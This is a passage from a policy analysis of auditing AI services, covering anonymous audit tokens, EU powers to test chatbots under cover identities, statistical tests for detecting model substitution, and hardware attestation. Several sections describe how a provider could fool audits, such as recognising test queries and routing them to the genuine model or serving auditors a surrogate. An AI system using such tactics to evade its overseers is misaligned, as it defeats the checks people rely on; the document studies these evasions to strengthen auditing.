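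The defence is to publish the keys where every holder sees the same list. Before using a token, the auditor checks it against the published key and discards it if the signature does not match. An issuer could still openly list 1,000 keys and assign one to each holder, so Davidson and colleagues recommend that users also limit how many keys they accept at a time. Auditors should also avoid tokens with hidden data fields, since one hidden bit could mark them as well as a second key could.

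An independent accreditation body has less reason to try this than a provider that issues the tokens itself. Holders should check in either case, because the provider might pressure the accreditation body, or the body might lose control of its systems.

### Stopping misuse

Providers have good reason to want auditors' names, because a stolen token for a security tier could help a criminal, and the provider would not know whom to ban. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for automated programs that visit websites, acknowledges that abuse controls based on identity are incompatible with anonymous access. Its design can limit each user's requests but does not support a list of banned users.

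The provider can still refuse any single dangerous request, but unlinkable tokens would hide attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days to detect such attacks.

Crapis and Buterin suggest a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a request breaks its rules. The provider cannot keep the money, so it earns nothing from false accusations, and each penalty appears on a public record. This would work badly for safety auditors, who ask for dangerous material on purpose. An honest provider might destroy their deposits, and a dishonest one could do so to make testing expensive.

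A temporary pseudonym is a more workable compromise. The auditor uses one token to open an account under a random name and keeps that name for a single conversation or a day's work. The provider can watch for an attack developing within the account and close the account, but cannot link it to the auditor's next one. A longer-lived pseudonym makes slow attacks easier to spot, but also gives the provider more clues that it is dealing with an auditor.

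## What EU authorities may test openly and under a cover identity

Some public authorities in the European Union have a legal right to give a false name to pass an identity check, while a private auditor who does so may be breaking the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) governs market surveillance, which means checking that products on sale meet EU rules. Article 14(4)(j) requires each member state to give the authorities it appoints for this work the power to "acquire product samples, including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer those samples for evidence of a breach. For example, an inspector can order a toy as an ordinary shopper would, so the seller can't pick out a good one.

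Authorities must use the power in proportion to the suspected harm, and they must respect fundamental rights and data protection. A member state may also require them to get a court's approval first.

### From toys to chatbots

The EU's AI Act extends this power to AI. Its Article 74, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, treats every AI system within the Act's scope as a product under the 2019 regulation and lets authorities acquire samples remotely. Free chatbots also count, because the European Parliament and Council included products that a business supplies without charge. Services from companies outside the EU count if their online offers target people in the EU.

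The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It added Article 75a, which gives the European Commission's AI Office all the powers in Article 14(4), including the use of a cover identity (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 75a*). The Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

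The powers apply to the AI systems listed in Article 75(1), which the European Commission's *Article 75* page reproduces:

- systems based on a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), if the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system
- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

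The first point does not apply to four kinds of system: those related to products under the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, those used in critical infrastructure, those used in the administration of justice, and those provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, so far as Article 74(6) covers them. The AI Office alone supervises everything on the list. It supervises the provider of each system. It supervises a company that merely uses the system only if that company is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

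ChatGPT meets both descriptions, since OpenAI developed the chatbot and its models and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the assistant. An authority may have to find out whose model a service uses before it can tell whether it is responsible for the case.

### Open access to general-purpose models

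Article 74 covers AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. The AI Office has a separate power to evaluate the general-purpose models underneath, but it can only use this power openly. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model if other information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks from models that pose them. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. Its request for access must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, so the provider knows about the evaluation before testing starts.

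In return, the evaluators can get much deeper access than OpenAI's embedded assessors had to negotiate for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can request any access the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for that access, so that a provider cannot obstruct the work with a slow connection.

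The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The agreements that METR, Apollo and Transluce made with OpenAI would probably count. These agreements would not automatically disqualify the groups, but a provider can object to an expert's independence, and may find it easiest to object to those with the most experience of this kind of access.

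### What switching off the logs hides

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider complies, its staff cannot read the questions afterwards to work out what interested the evaluators. They also cannot search customer accounts for the same wording, so the Commission could ask the same question from a covert account with less risk that the provider identifies the account.

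Even with logging disabled, the provider knows that the Commission is testing and can automatically route its account to a surrogate model. The provider's staff can also tell from the load on their servers when the evaluators are working and roughly how much they are asking. The Commission would have to inspect the infrastructure to confirm that logging is off.

The Commission could keep its questions entirely hidden from the provider only by running a copy of the weights on its own computers. The implementing regulation allows access to weights but does not specify whether the Commission can take a copy. Testing a copy would also leave out the filters and routing that customers encounter.

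The Commission loses some evidence when it has the logs disabled. A full log might show which model answered each question, and without one the Commission cannot use the provider's records to prove that a surrogate was answering. Disabling the logs also makes it harder to notice someone using an evaluator's stolen password. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could record that an account connected, but not what the evaluator asked or read, while the Commission keeps its own complete record.

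### A chatbot that gets children's doses wrong

Suppose a parents' group complains to the AI Office that a chatbot often gives wrong doses for children's medicines. The company's published tests show few such errors. The Office is responsible for the case because the company developed both the chatbot and its underlying model, and sells the chatbot as a general assistant rather than a medical device.

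Article 75a lets the Office use its powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, "even before starting an investigation". It can buy several subscriptions under cover identities and ask about doses as a worried parent would. It does not have to tell the company anything at this stage. It should make these purchases first, because using its other main powers would show the company that the Office is interested in it.

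| Power | What it applies to | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Buying samples under a cover identity | AI systems | Nothing at the time |
| Requesting information | AI systems | The legal basis, the purpose and what the Office wants to know |
| Inspecting premises or records | AI systems | The subject and purpose, when the inspection takes place |
| Ordering access to the system | AI systems | That the Office is about to examine it |
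| Evaluating a model under Article 92 | General-purpose models | The legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline |

Suppose the chatbot gets 72 of 400 covert questions wrong (18 per cent). If the Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, it can open an investigation, and it must notify the company when it does. It would be wise to send an order to preserve records with that notice, before the company deletes them on its ordinary schedule.

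The Office can then order access to the chatbot and put comparable questions to the audit endpoint. If only 24 of 400 answers are wrong there, or 6 per cent, the gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A difference between the two interfaces could still be an innocent one.

The Office may keep buying samples covertly after it has notified the company, but by then the company may have improved the chatbot's answers about doses for everyone. Parents would benefit, but new samples would no longer show how the chatbot answered when the group complained.

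The Office has a harder legal problem, because a wrong dose does not automatically breach the AI Act. The Act's accuracy requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and a general assistant is not normally one. *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025) points out that Recital 156, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows authorities to take measures against any AI system that presents a risk. But Article 75a requires suspected non-compliance before the Office can open an investigation, and the company could argue that bad answers alone do not meet that requirement.

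### How the right to be heard exposes the evidence

Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 gives a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against its product. In urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The authority must state the exact grounds for any measure it takes. Recital 34 of the final text of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) extends these rights to providers of AI systems. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office must also send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that there has been a breach.

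The company cannot answer a charge about 72 wrong doses without seeing at least some of the questions and answers. Once it has them, two weeks is plenty of time to trace the accounts that sent them and any linked accounts, and to learn how the Office writes its questions. The Office should therefore expect to use each cover identity for only one case.

The company may also need these details to check that the accounts used normal settings and that the graders marked the answers correctly. A company that saw only an error rate could not raise an objection like OpenAI's about the timing of the ChatGPT for Teens tests.

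To limit the damage, the Office can pay for each account separately and connect from different networks. It can also open some accounts and leave them unused until the company claims to have fixed the problem. Unused accounts have produced no evidence, so the Office has nothing from them to disclose. Once it has questioned the system through an account, though, it should not leave out the answers because they favour the company.

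The procedure for general-purpose models is different and might protect cover identities better. The company gets at least 21 days to respond and can see the file once it has received the preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the unredacted documents go only to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the company. These experts could check the covert evidence without revealing the test accounts to the company's engineers. This procedure does not apply to the chatbot case, but recital 33 of the Omnibus envisages that the Commission can adopt rules on file access there too.

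A case can also end before anyone has fully tested the evidence. The company may offer commitments, such as sending all questions about children's doses to a more accurate model. The Office can accept these, make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, but it would need new covert accounts to detect that.

### Is a subscription a sample?

Article 14(4)(j) seems to be written for products that an inspector can take away. A chatbot subscriber receives only answers, while the product stays on the provider's servers. A provider could argue that its service cannot be "sampled", and that the authority therefore had no right to use a false name.

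The argument is probably too narrow. The AI Act treats AI systems as products even when they have no physical form, and it specifically allows authorities to acquire samples remotely. If hosted services fell outside the power, that provision would be of little use for the AI systems people use most. But as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note, the Act never explains what "remotely" means. They think it probably lets an authority act without being in the same country as the company, a reading that would also cover ordering a physical product, such as a robot, from abroad. When they wrote, no court had referred a question about Regulation 2019/1020 to the EU's Court of Justice, although the regulation had applied since July 2021.

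According to recital 33 in the Council of the EU's text, the AI Office also may not use a general power to avoid the conditions that the Omnibus places on a more specific one, such as those on information requests and inspections. Article 75a sets no special conditions for cover identities, so the Office can probably use that power as it stands.

A chatbot may also change overnight, and the authority cannot preserve the earlier version for the company's experts to examine. Instead, it has to record every question, answer and setting, and the time of each exchange. Article 14(5) lets authorities use any information as evidence regardless of its format, so the format of the record should not be an obstacle.

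### Reverse-engineering and terms of service

An authority can reverse-engineer a hosted chatbot by varying its questions to find out what triggers a change in behaviour, trying to reconstruct the hidden system prompt, or examining the code of a phone app. It cannot take the model apart as it could a toy, because the subscription does not include the model's weights.

The power to reverse-engineer a sample also does not permit an authority to break into the provider's servers. Article 74 of the AI Act separately provides for access to source code, but only if the system is high-risk, the code is necessary to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and other tests have failed to settle the matter. These conditions would be pointless if an authority could get the code by hacking.

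The 2019 regulation does not mention providers' terms of service. A court would be unlikely to let a ban on false names or reverse-engineering in those terms block a covert purchase, because any company could then exempt itself from the power by adding such a ban. That does not mean the provider must keep the inspector's account open. A company that closes every account showing signs of automation might close it without knowing whose it was.

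Identity checks are a bigger practical obstacle. An authority may be allowed to use a cover identity but have no passport or bank card to support it. Regulation 2019/1020 does not cover how to obtain these, which leaves the matter to national law. The AI Office can ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, and in some countries that authority may be better placed to get the documents. Without them, an authority may be unable to get covert access to a restricted service such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

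### What authorities can test before the high-risk rules apply

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards were not ready and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Before the December 2027 date, an authority can covertly test a recruitment tool for accuracy but cannot penalise the provider for missing the Act's accuracy requirements.

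The delay also weakens the open powers over AI systems. Article 74 gives authorities access to training data and source code only for high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that defines those systems has been postponed. Authorities will probably be unable to use these two powers before the new dates. The delay does not cover the power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92.

The Act's transparency duties have also applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. An authority can open an account to check whether a chatbot tells people they are talking to a machine. Companies that sell generative AI must mark its output as artificial, though systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to comply. An inspector can now buy an ordinary subscription to any of these services, generate pictures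 and look for the marks.

New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, also took effect on 2 December. Covert testing suits the ban on non-consensual intimate images well, since a provider could easily block such requests from a known auditor and allow them from customers. Tests for child sexual abuse material could themselves produce illegal images, and a cover identity does not determine whether an official may create them.

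Covert tests run now may be useful again when the high-risk rules begin. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A provider that updates its service every few weeks might claim that none of its changes were significant. An authority with dated samples from before the deadline could check part of that claim without relying on the provider's change log.

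Outsiders may not find out how often authorities use the power. The AI Office does not have to tell a provider about a covert purchase before opening an investigation, so it could have made such purchases even if no cases are public.

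## Checking that customers get the audited model

Suppose the AI Office has openly examined a model's weights and has also bought subscriptions under cover identities. Its findings about the weights apply to subscribers only if the provider serves them the same weights, with the same filters and routing, that the Office examined. The Office can look for evidence of this by comparing the examined model's answers with those it gets through its subscriptions, or it can ask the provider for technical proof of what it is running.

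### Comparing two sets of random answers

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the tokens it rates as likely. The same model can therefore answer a question differently each time, and two different models can give the same answer. So the auditor has to collect many answers from each source and test whether both sets could have come from the same model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test, and Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) adapted one to language models in *Model Equality Testing*.

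Suppose the auditor asks the audited model four times to name a fruit and gets "apple" each time. The same request, sent four times through a customer account, then returns "pear" each time.

1. The auditor works out how often two answers from the same source agree. They always do, so the agreement within each source is 1.
2. It works out how often an answer from one source agrees with an answer from the other. They never do, so the agreement between the sources is 0.
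3. It adds the two figures for agreement within a source and subtracts twice the agreement between them: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2.
4. It divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way and repeats the calculation. Only 2 of the 70 divisions give a score as high as 2. If both sources ran the same model, a gap this large would therefore appear about 3 per cent of the time.

If the audited model had instead answered "apple" three times and "pear" once, and the customer account had done the reverse, the score would be only 0.25. Of the 70 divisions, 34 would score at least that high, so the auditor would have learned almost nothing and would need more answers.

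For longer answers, the test replaces agreement with a measure of similarity, *k*, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. "Give the child water" and "Give the child milk" match in three positions out of four. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the audited model, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the customers' service, the distance between the sources is

E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

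where E means the average over many answers.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue snippets of Wikipedia, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. They tested altered versions of five open models. Some had a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. Others were quantised, with each weight stored in fewer digits to save memory and computing. The test's median power, or chance of detecting an altered model, was 77.4 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of flagging an unaltered one.

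They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. Together AI's endpoints all passed.

Gao and colleagues could run Meta's published weights to get answers for comparison. If a provider keeps its weights private, the auditor needs answers from the version it examined, which it can collect during the open audit. After its access ends, it can keep comparing these with the answers customers get, at least until the provider updates the model.

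### When only some queries go to a cheaper model

A provider can save money by sending only some queries to a cheaper model, which leaves most answers genuine. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues mixed answers from full-precision Llama models with answers from quantised copies. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the two-sample test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. On the smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20 per cent even when the copy gave every answer.

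That is far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, so an auditor should not assume that a published power figure applies to its own case. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell quantised from original models by their output, but they did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is is also unreliable, because a system prompt can instruct it to give another model's name.

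A newer test needs the audited model's weights, which an open audit can supply. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes how the auditor runs the weights on each answer from the service and measures how surprising the model finds each token. The answer's score is

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>*t*</sub>²),

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprise at token *t*, *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average surprise if the model had chosen that token itself, and *σ*<sub>*t*</sub>² is the variance. Suppose the model has two options at each of ten points in an answer, and picks the rarer one 10 per cent of the time. It should make about one rare choice. An answer with four scores (4 − 1)/√(10 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.2. The test counts the answers that score above 3.

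Before counting, the auditor adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model makes unlikely choices, until the whole batch looks typical. If an honest provider uses a different temperature, all its answers shift, so the adjustment removes most of the difference. But if a provider occasionally substitutes another model, the batch will contain a few odd answers that no single temperature can explain.

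With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. TokenRhythm classed these services as honest based on their documentation and a short check, so some may not have been. Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect 10 per cent substitution when the company calibrated it to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The new test's power depended on how much the provider substituted, as the table shows for short answers when the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

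| Share of requests sent to the older model | Requests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 9% |
| 10% | 200 | 33% |
| 10% | 400 | 62% |
| 25% | 200 | 73% |

Most other substitutes were easier to catch. But when the older release came from its developer's own platform and gave longer answers, the test never detected 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests.

Resellers have a similar incentive to substitute models, and they are easier to test because the auditor can compare them with the developer's official service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They ask five such questions 50 times each, then compare how often the model picks each option with how often that option appears in 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service.

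Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, with one as the advertised model and the other as the substitute. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. These were controlled substitutions, so the study does not show how many real resellers cheat. Services that mix two models were tested only in simulation.

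An auditor may also want to know how many customers a substitution affects. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate this from the share of answers that look unusual for the advertised model. Let *a* be that share when the model is genuine, *q* the share when the substitute answers, and *f* the share in the service under test. The fraction of requests sent to the substitute is then

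(*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*).

If *a* is 2 per cent, *q* is 42 per cent and *f* is 14 per cent, the provider is sending 12/40, or 30 per cent, of requests to the substitute. The auditor needs to know which substitute the provider uses to measure *q*. At 30 per cent substitution, the test had an average power of 85 per cent for pairs of models that differed clearly enough, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases.

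### When the provider recognises the test queries

Test queries can be easy to recognise, since few customers ask a chatbot to pick a colour 50 times. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends any match to the genuine model, and sends ordinary queries to a substitute. If the provider recognises every test query, the auditor compares the genuine model with itself, and sending more queries does not help.

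The test also becomes weaker if the provider can recognise even some of the audit queries. Suppose a provider sends a quarter of ordinary queries to the older model in the table above, but recognises four out of five audit queries and answers those with the audited model. Only 5 per cent of the audit queries then reach the older model, so with 200 requests the chance of detection falls from 73 to 9 per cent. An estimate of how many customers are affected would also be only a fifth of the true figure.

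Miao and colleagues leave this problem to future work. *KBF* (2026), which describes another test for resellers, recommends questions that resemble ordinary requests and are easy to replace. With a test that scores any text against the audited weights, the auditor can use realistic new conversations from covert accounts instead of a fixed list. If a test relies on a model's habits, the provider may also be able to train a cheaper model to copy them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers fooled such tests this way.

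### Proving what the provider runs

The auditor can make a later substitution easier to prove by recording a digest of the weights during the open audit. The digest is a cryptographic commitment, like the one in the oblivious audit. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends digests and digital signatures to stop a provider from substituting a cleaned-up model during an evaluation.

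A commitment takes little time to compute, even for a very large model. If the weights fill a terabyte and a computer processes two gigabytes a second, it takes a little over eight minutes. The auditor can also make digests of the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules. But a digest only identifies a file, so the provider can keep the audited weights on a disk, show that they still match, and use a different model to answer its customers.

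Trusted hardware can connect the digest of the audited weights to a running service. A processor with a trusted execution environment runs a program in a protected part of memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the processor makes a digest of it and signs that digest with a key from the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the program accepts only weights with the audited digest, a valid attestation shows that the audited model is running on that machine.

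Attestation would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cheating rule was part of the software in every car. A chatbot's program could also contain a rule for auditors' accounts. Attestation would confirm only that this program was running, so someone would still have to read the code to find the rule.

The provider could also place its router outside the protected memory and use it to send auditors to an attested machine and customers to an ordinary one. To prevent this, each customer's app would have to check the attestation and encrypt the question so that only the attested machine could read it. If the provider writes the app, an outsider would have to check the app as well.

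With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider would send each answer with a mathematical proof that it came from running the committed weights on the customer's question. This would not reveal the weights or depend on a chip. The proof covers only the calculation it describes, so if it doesn't cover the system prompt, the provider can still tell the genuine model to behave differently for customers.

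| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost for a frontier model | Filters, system prompts and routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The digest function, and that the digest came from the files it tested | Minutes of computing per version | Identifies any files it includes, but not whether they are in use |
| Trusted hardware | The chip's design, its maker's signing keys and its protection against tampering | Uncertain, since tests on one chip do not settle it | Covers them if they run inside the protected memory |
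| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Uncertain, and probably very high | Covers them only if the proof includes those steps |

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted hardware the most promising way to protect confidential data in a remote evaluation, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. A month later, Cai and colleagues measured its overhead on a model with eight billion weights, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. This only partly answers the question, because a frontier model runs across many chips and the connections between them also need protection.

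The evidence on zero-knowledge proofs is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. That figure is too old to show how long a proof takes today, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial, so an auditor cannot count on getting a proof with every chatbot answer.

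### Checking a sample of answers

The provider could instead give customers a signed receipt with each answer. The receipt would contain the random seed (a starting number that determines the model's random choices) and digests of the question, answer, weights and system prompt. The auditor could later ask customers for a random selection of receipts, with the questions and answers, and rerun those questions on the weights it examined. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this kind of check, which uses a shared seed, from tests that only compare the overall pattern of answers. With the same seed, the auditor knows almost exactly what each answer should be, but it has to allow for small differences because chips do not all round numbers the same way.

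As in the oblivious audit, the provider would have to commit itself before knowing which answers the auditor would check. With 300 checks, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that used a substitute model for only 1 per cent of its answers. Customers would have to agree to share their conversations, and the auditor would need a computer that it controlled, probably on the provider's premises. The questions would come from real customers, so the provider could not pick them out by how they were written, as it might with covert queries.

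### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

An honest provider can fail these tests. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers offering the same model, and their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute the differences to quantisation and to variations in the low-level software that runs the models. Miao and colleagues changed the instructions to a DeepSeek model in several ways, such as telling it to answer in lower case. Their test then flagged the model in at least 99 of 100 audits, although the model itself was the same.

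The pattern of the differences offers a first clue, and the provider's records can help to confirm the cause.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Everyone's answers change from the same date | The date and digest of every version |
| Quantisation | Small differences on many questions, perhaps only at busy times | Which copies used lower precision, and when |
| Regional rules | Answers differ by country | The rule, where it applies and since when |
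| Safety filters | Answers differ only on certain topics | For each answer, which filter acted and which model replied |
| Experiments on users | Accounts in the same country get different answers at the same time | The rule for assigning accounts, and each account's group |

A provider's experiment is suspicious if auditors' accounts keep ending up in the better group. Suppose a provider says it is testing a safer version on a random 10 per cent of accounts, and all five of the auditor's disclosed accounts get it. If the assignment were random, the chance of this would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The provider can avoid the suspicion by committing to the assignment rule before the experiment begins, so that the auditor can check which group each account should have been in.

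Safety filters are harder to judge because they act on the same questions that safety auditors ask. Anthropic declared that it sent flagged Claude Fable 5 prompts to a weaker model, but a two-sample test on dangerous questions would still have detected a second model. The auditor would have to check that the filter treated customers and auditors the same way when they sent the same text.

Providers write these records themselves, so an auditor should not accept one that appears only after a failed test. If the provider sent the auditor a digest of its logs every day, any later change to an entry would create a mismatch with the digest. This would not catch entries that were false when written, but rerunning a sample of answers would expose some of them.

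Even if the cause is innocent, the evaluators may have to repeat at least some tests. For example, the provider may have quantised the model after the evaluators tested the full version, which could have affected its safety.

### How much covert testing is still necessary

Technical proof could replace much of the covert testing for substituted models. An auditor who compares text may need hundreds of answers and can still mistake a changed setting for a different model. An app that checks an attestation can detect an unapproved program on its first connection. If a provider sent a random 5 per cent of customers to unattested machines, an auditor with 59 covert accounts would have a 95 per cent chance of having at least one sent there. Every customer's app has to make this check, because if only auditors' apps did, the provider would know whom to send to the attested machines.

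Auditors would still need covert accounts to find out how the service behaves. An attestation can show that the approved filter is running, but not that the filter stops a teenager from getting dangerous advice after an hour of conversation. It also can't show that the code has no rule for treating auditors differently, since the people who read the code may have missed one. Covert questions might reveal such a rule if the provider didn't recognise that they came from auditors.

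Frequent updates would limit the savings. A digest changes completely whether the provider fixes a typo in the system prompt or replaces the model, so a new digest shows only that something has changed. If the provider updates the service every week and evaluators can inspect it only twice a year, most versions will reach customers without an inspection. Evaluators can run covert tests between inspections, but these will show only how the service answers, not which change caused any difference in its answers.

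## Splitting open and covert audits between institutions

One institution could both inspect a provider's systems and covertly test its service between inspections, or two institutions could divide the work. A split could protect the inspectors' access and the testers' secrecy, but each side would know less about what the other had found.

### The argument for separation

AISI, CAISI and the embedded evaluators depend on agreements that a provider can end. Covert tests could make a provider less willing to continue, although the evidence for this is indirect. METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of discouraging developers influenced how they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI had invited the investigation. A hidden test would probably strain relations more. An institute could reduce the strain by announcing in advance that it also tests from undisclosed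 accounts, as Artificial Analysis does. A provider that signs an agreement knowing this has less reason to complain if it discovers a test.

An evaluator embedded with a provider also becomes easier to recognise, and their name or writing style could give them away if they later pose as a customer. They may become easier to influence too. After months with the company's engineers, they may accept an explanation that an outsider would check.

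Airport security offers some evidence that covert tests are less reliable when testers are close to the people they test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its screeners by trying to smuggle guns and simulated bombs past them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2019 that a new process at TSA's Inspection office had produced good information. The tests that TSA staff ran at their local airports were less reliable, and GAO identified local practices that could be compromising them. In another GAO review, an independent contractor's tests indicated that TSA's own covert tests had probably overstated screeners' performance. TSA's local testers worked for the agency they were testing, so they were closer to it than an outside evaluator is to an AI company.

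Assigning covert testing to another body protects an institute's access only if the provider believes the two are separate. If both answer to the same minister, the provider may hold the institute responsible for the covert tests as well.

### The case for one body

Covert testers need information to decide what to test and how. GAO reported in 2008 that TSA's inspectors used intelligence about terrorist threats to design their tests and choose airports. CAISI's team used early access to learn how ChatGPT Agent worked before attacking the released product.

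Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 5 per cent of questions on one of 200 topics, and to none on the others. A tester with 2,000 questions and no leads can ask ten about each topic, which gives a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. If an open auditor narrows the search to five topics, the tester can ask 400 questions about each and should see about 20 dangerous answers. The tester needs only the list of topics, which a separate institution could supply.

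Findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that TSA had improved its covert tests, but that a new process for fixing the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked. Splitting open and covert audits between two institutions would add another handover.

Two bodies also need two sets of managers, lawyers and technical staff. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, made a similar argument about cost when it called for a single EU agency to check cars. Europeans drive the same models, so one authority doing spot checks would save work for many national ones. That is a good argument against 27 countries each testing the same chatbot covertly, but not for having one body do both the covert tests and the open evaluations.

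### Undercover applicants for health insurance

GAO does both open and covert audits itself. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes how its staff applied for subsidised health insurance on the federal Marketplace as 20 invented people. They behaved as ordinary applicants would, made phone calls when told to, and forged documents where the test required it.

In October 2024, GAO applied for coverage for four of the invented people, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, and all four got it. GAO then applied for 2025 coverage for all 20, and 18 had it as of September, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025). Their subsidies totalled more than $10,000 a month. GAO cautions that these results do not generalise to all enrolments.

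For the same review, GAO openly obtained enrolment records from the agency that runs the Marketplace, compared them with death and tax records, and interviewed officials. Nearly 66,000 Social Security numbers appeared on more than a year's worth of insurance for 2024, a possible sign of identity fraud. The covert applications showed that an invented person could be approved, and the records gave some idea of how common the problem might be.

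GAO could conduct both open and covert audits because it works for Congress. The agency it audited could not end the relationship in response to the undercover applications, whereas a company could end a voluntary agreement.

Being detected is also a bigger risk for an AI auditor than for GAO. A marketplace passes GAO's test by spotting the fictitious applicant, but an AI provider that spots a fictitious customer can cheat by serving it a surrogate model.

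### Car approval after Volkswagen

In the EU, a national approval authority certifies each type of car before it goes on sale, and a market surveillance authority checks cars already on the market. EUobserver's *EU states forsook oversight on car emissions* reports that several of the bodies responsible for these later checks admitted they did none before the Volkswagen scandal. Transport & Environment studied answers that the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg approval authorities gave to the European Parliament, and concluded that none had checked cars beyond the approval test.

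The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires a "strict separation" of the two roles. One organisation may house both authorities if it manages them autonomously in separate structures. The regulation also sets a minimum number of tests, since separation alone would not make an inactive authority run any. Each country must test one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before, with a minimum of five tests. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must therefore run at least 70 tests, of which at least 14 must cover emissions.

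The European Commission also runs its own tests. It cannot hire the laboratory that did the original approval test. It can choose cars for the manufacturer to supply, or test a registered car with the owner's agreement, which is closer to a covert purchase. But it must first notify the country that approved the car. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission can now withdraw approvals and impose penalties.

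The separate authorities still share information. The approval authority must give the surveillance authority the certificate and its attachments, and must review its approval if it learns of a suspected breach. Surveillance authorities can also demand access to a car's software.

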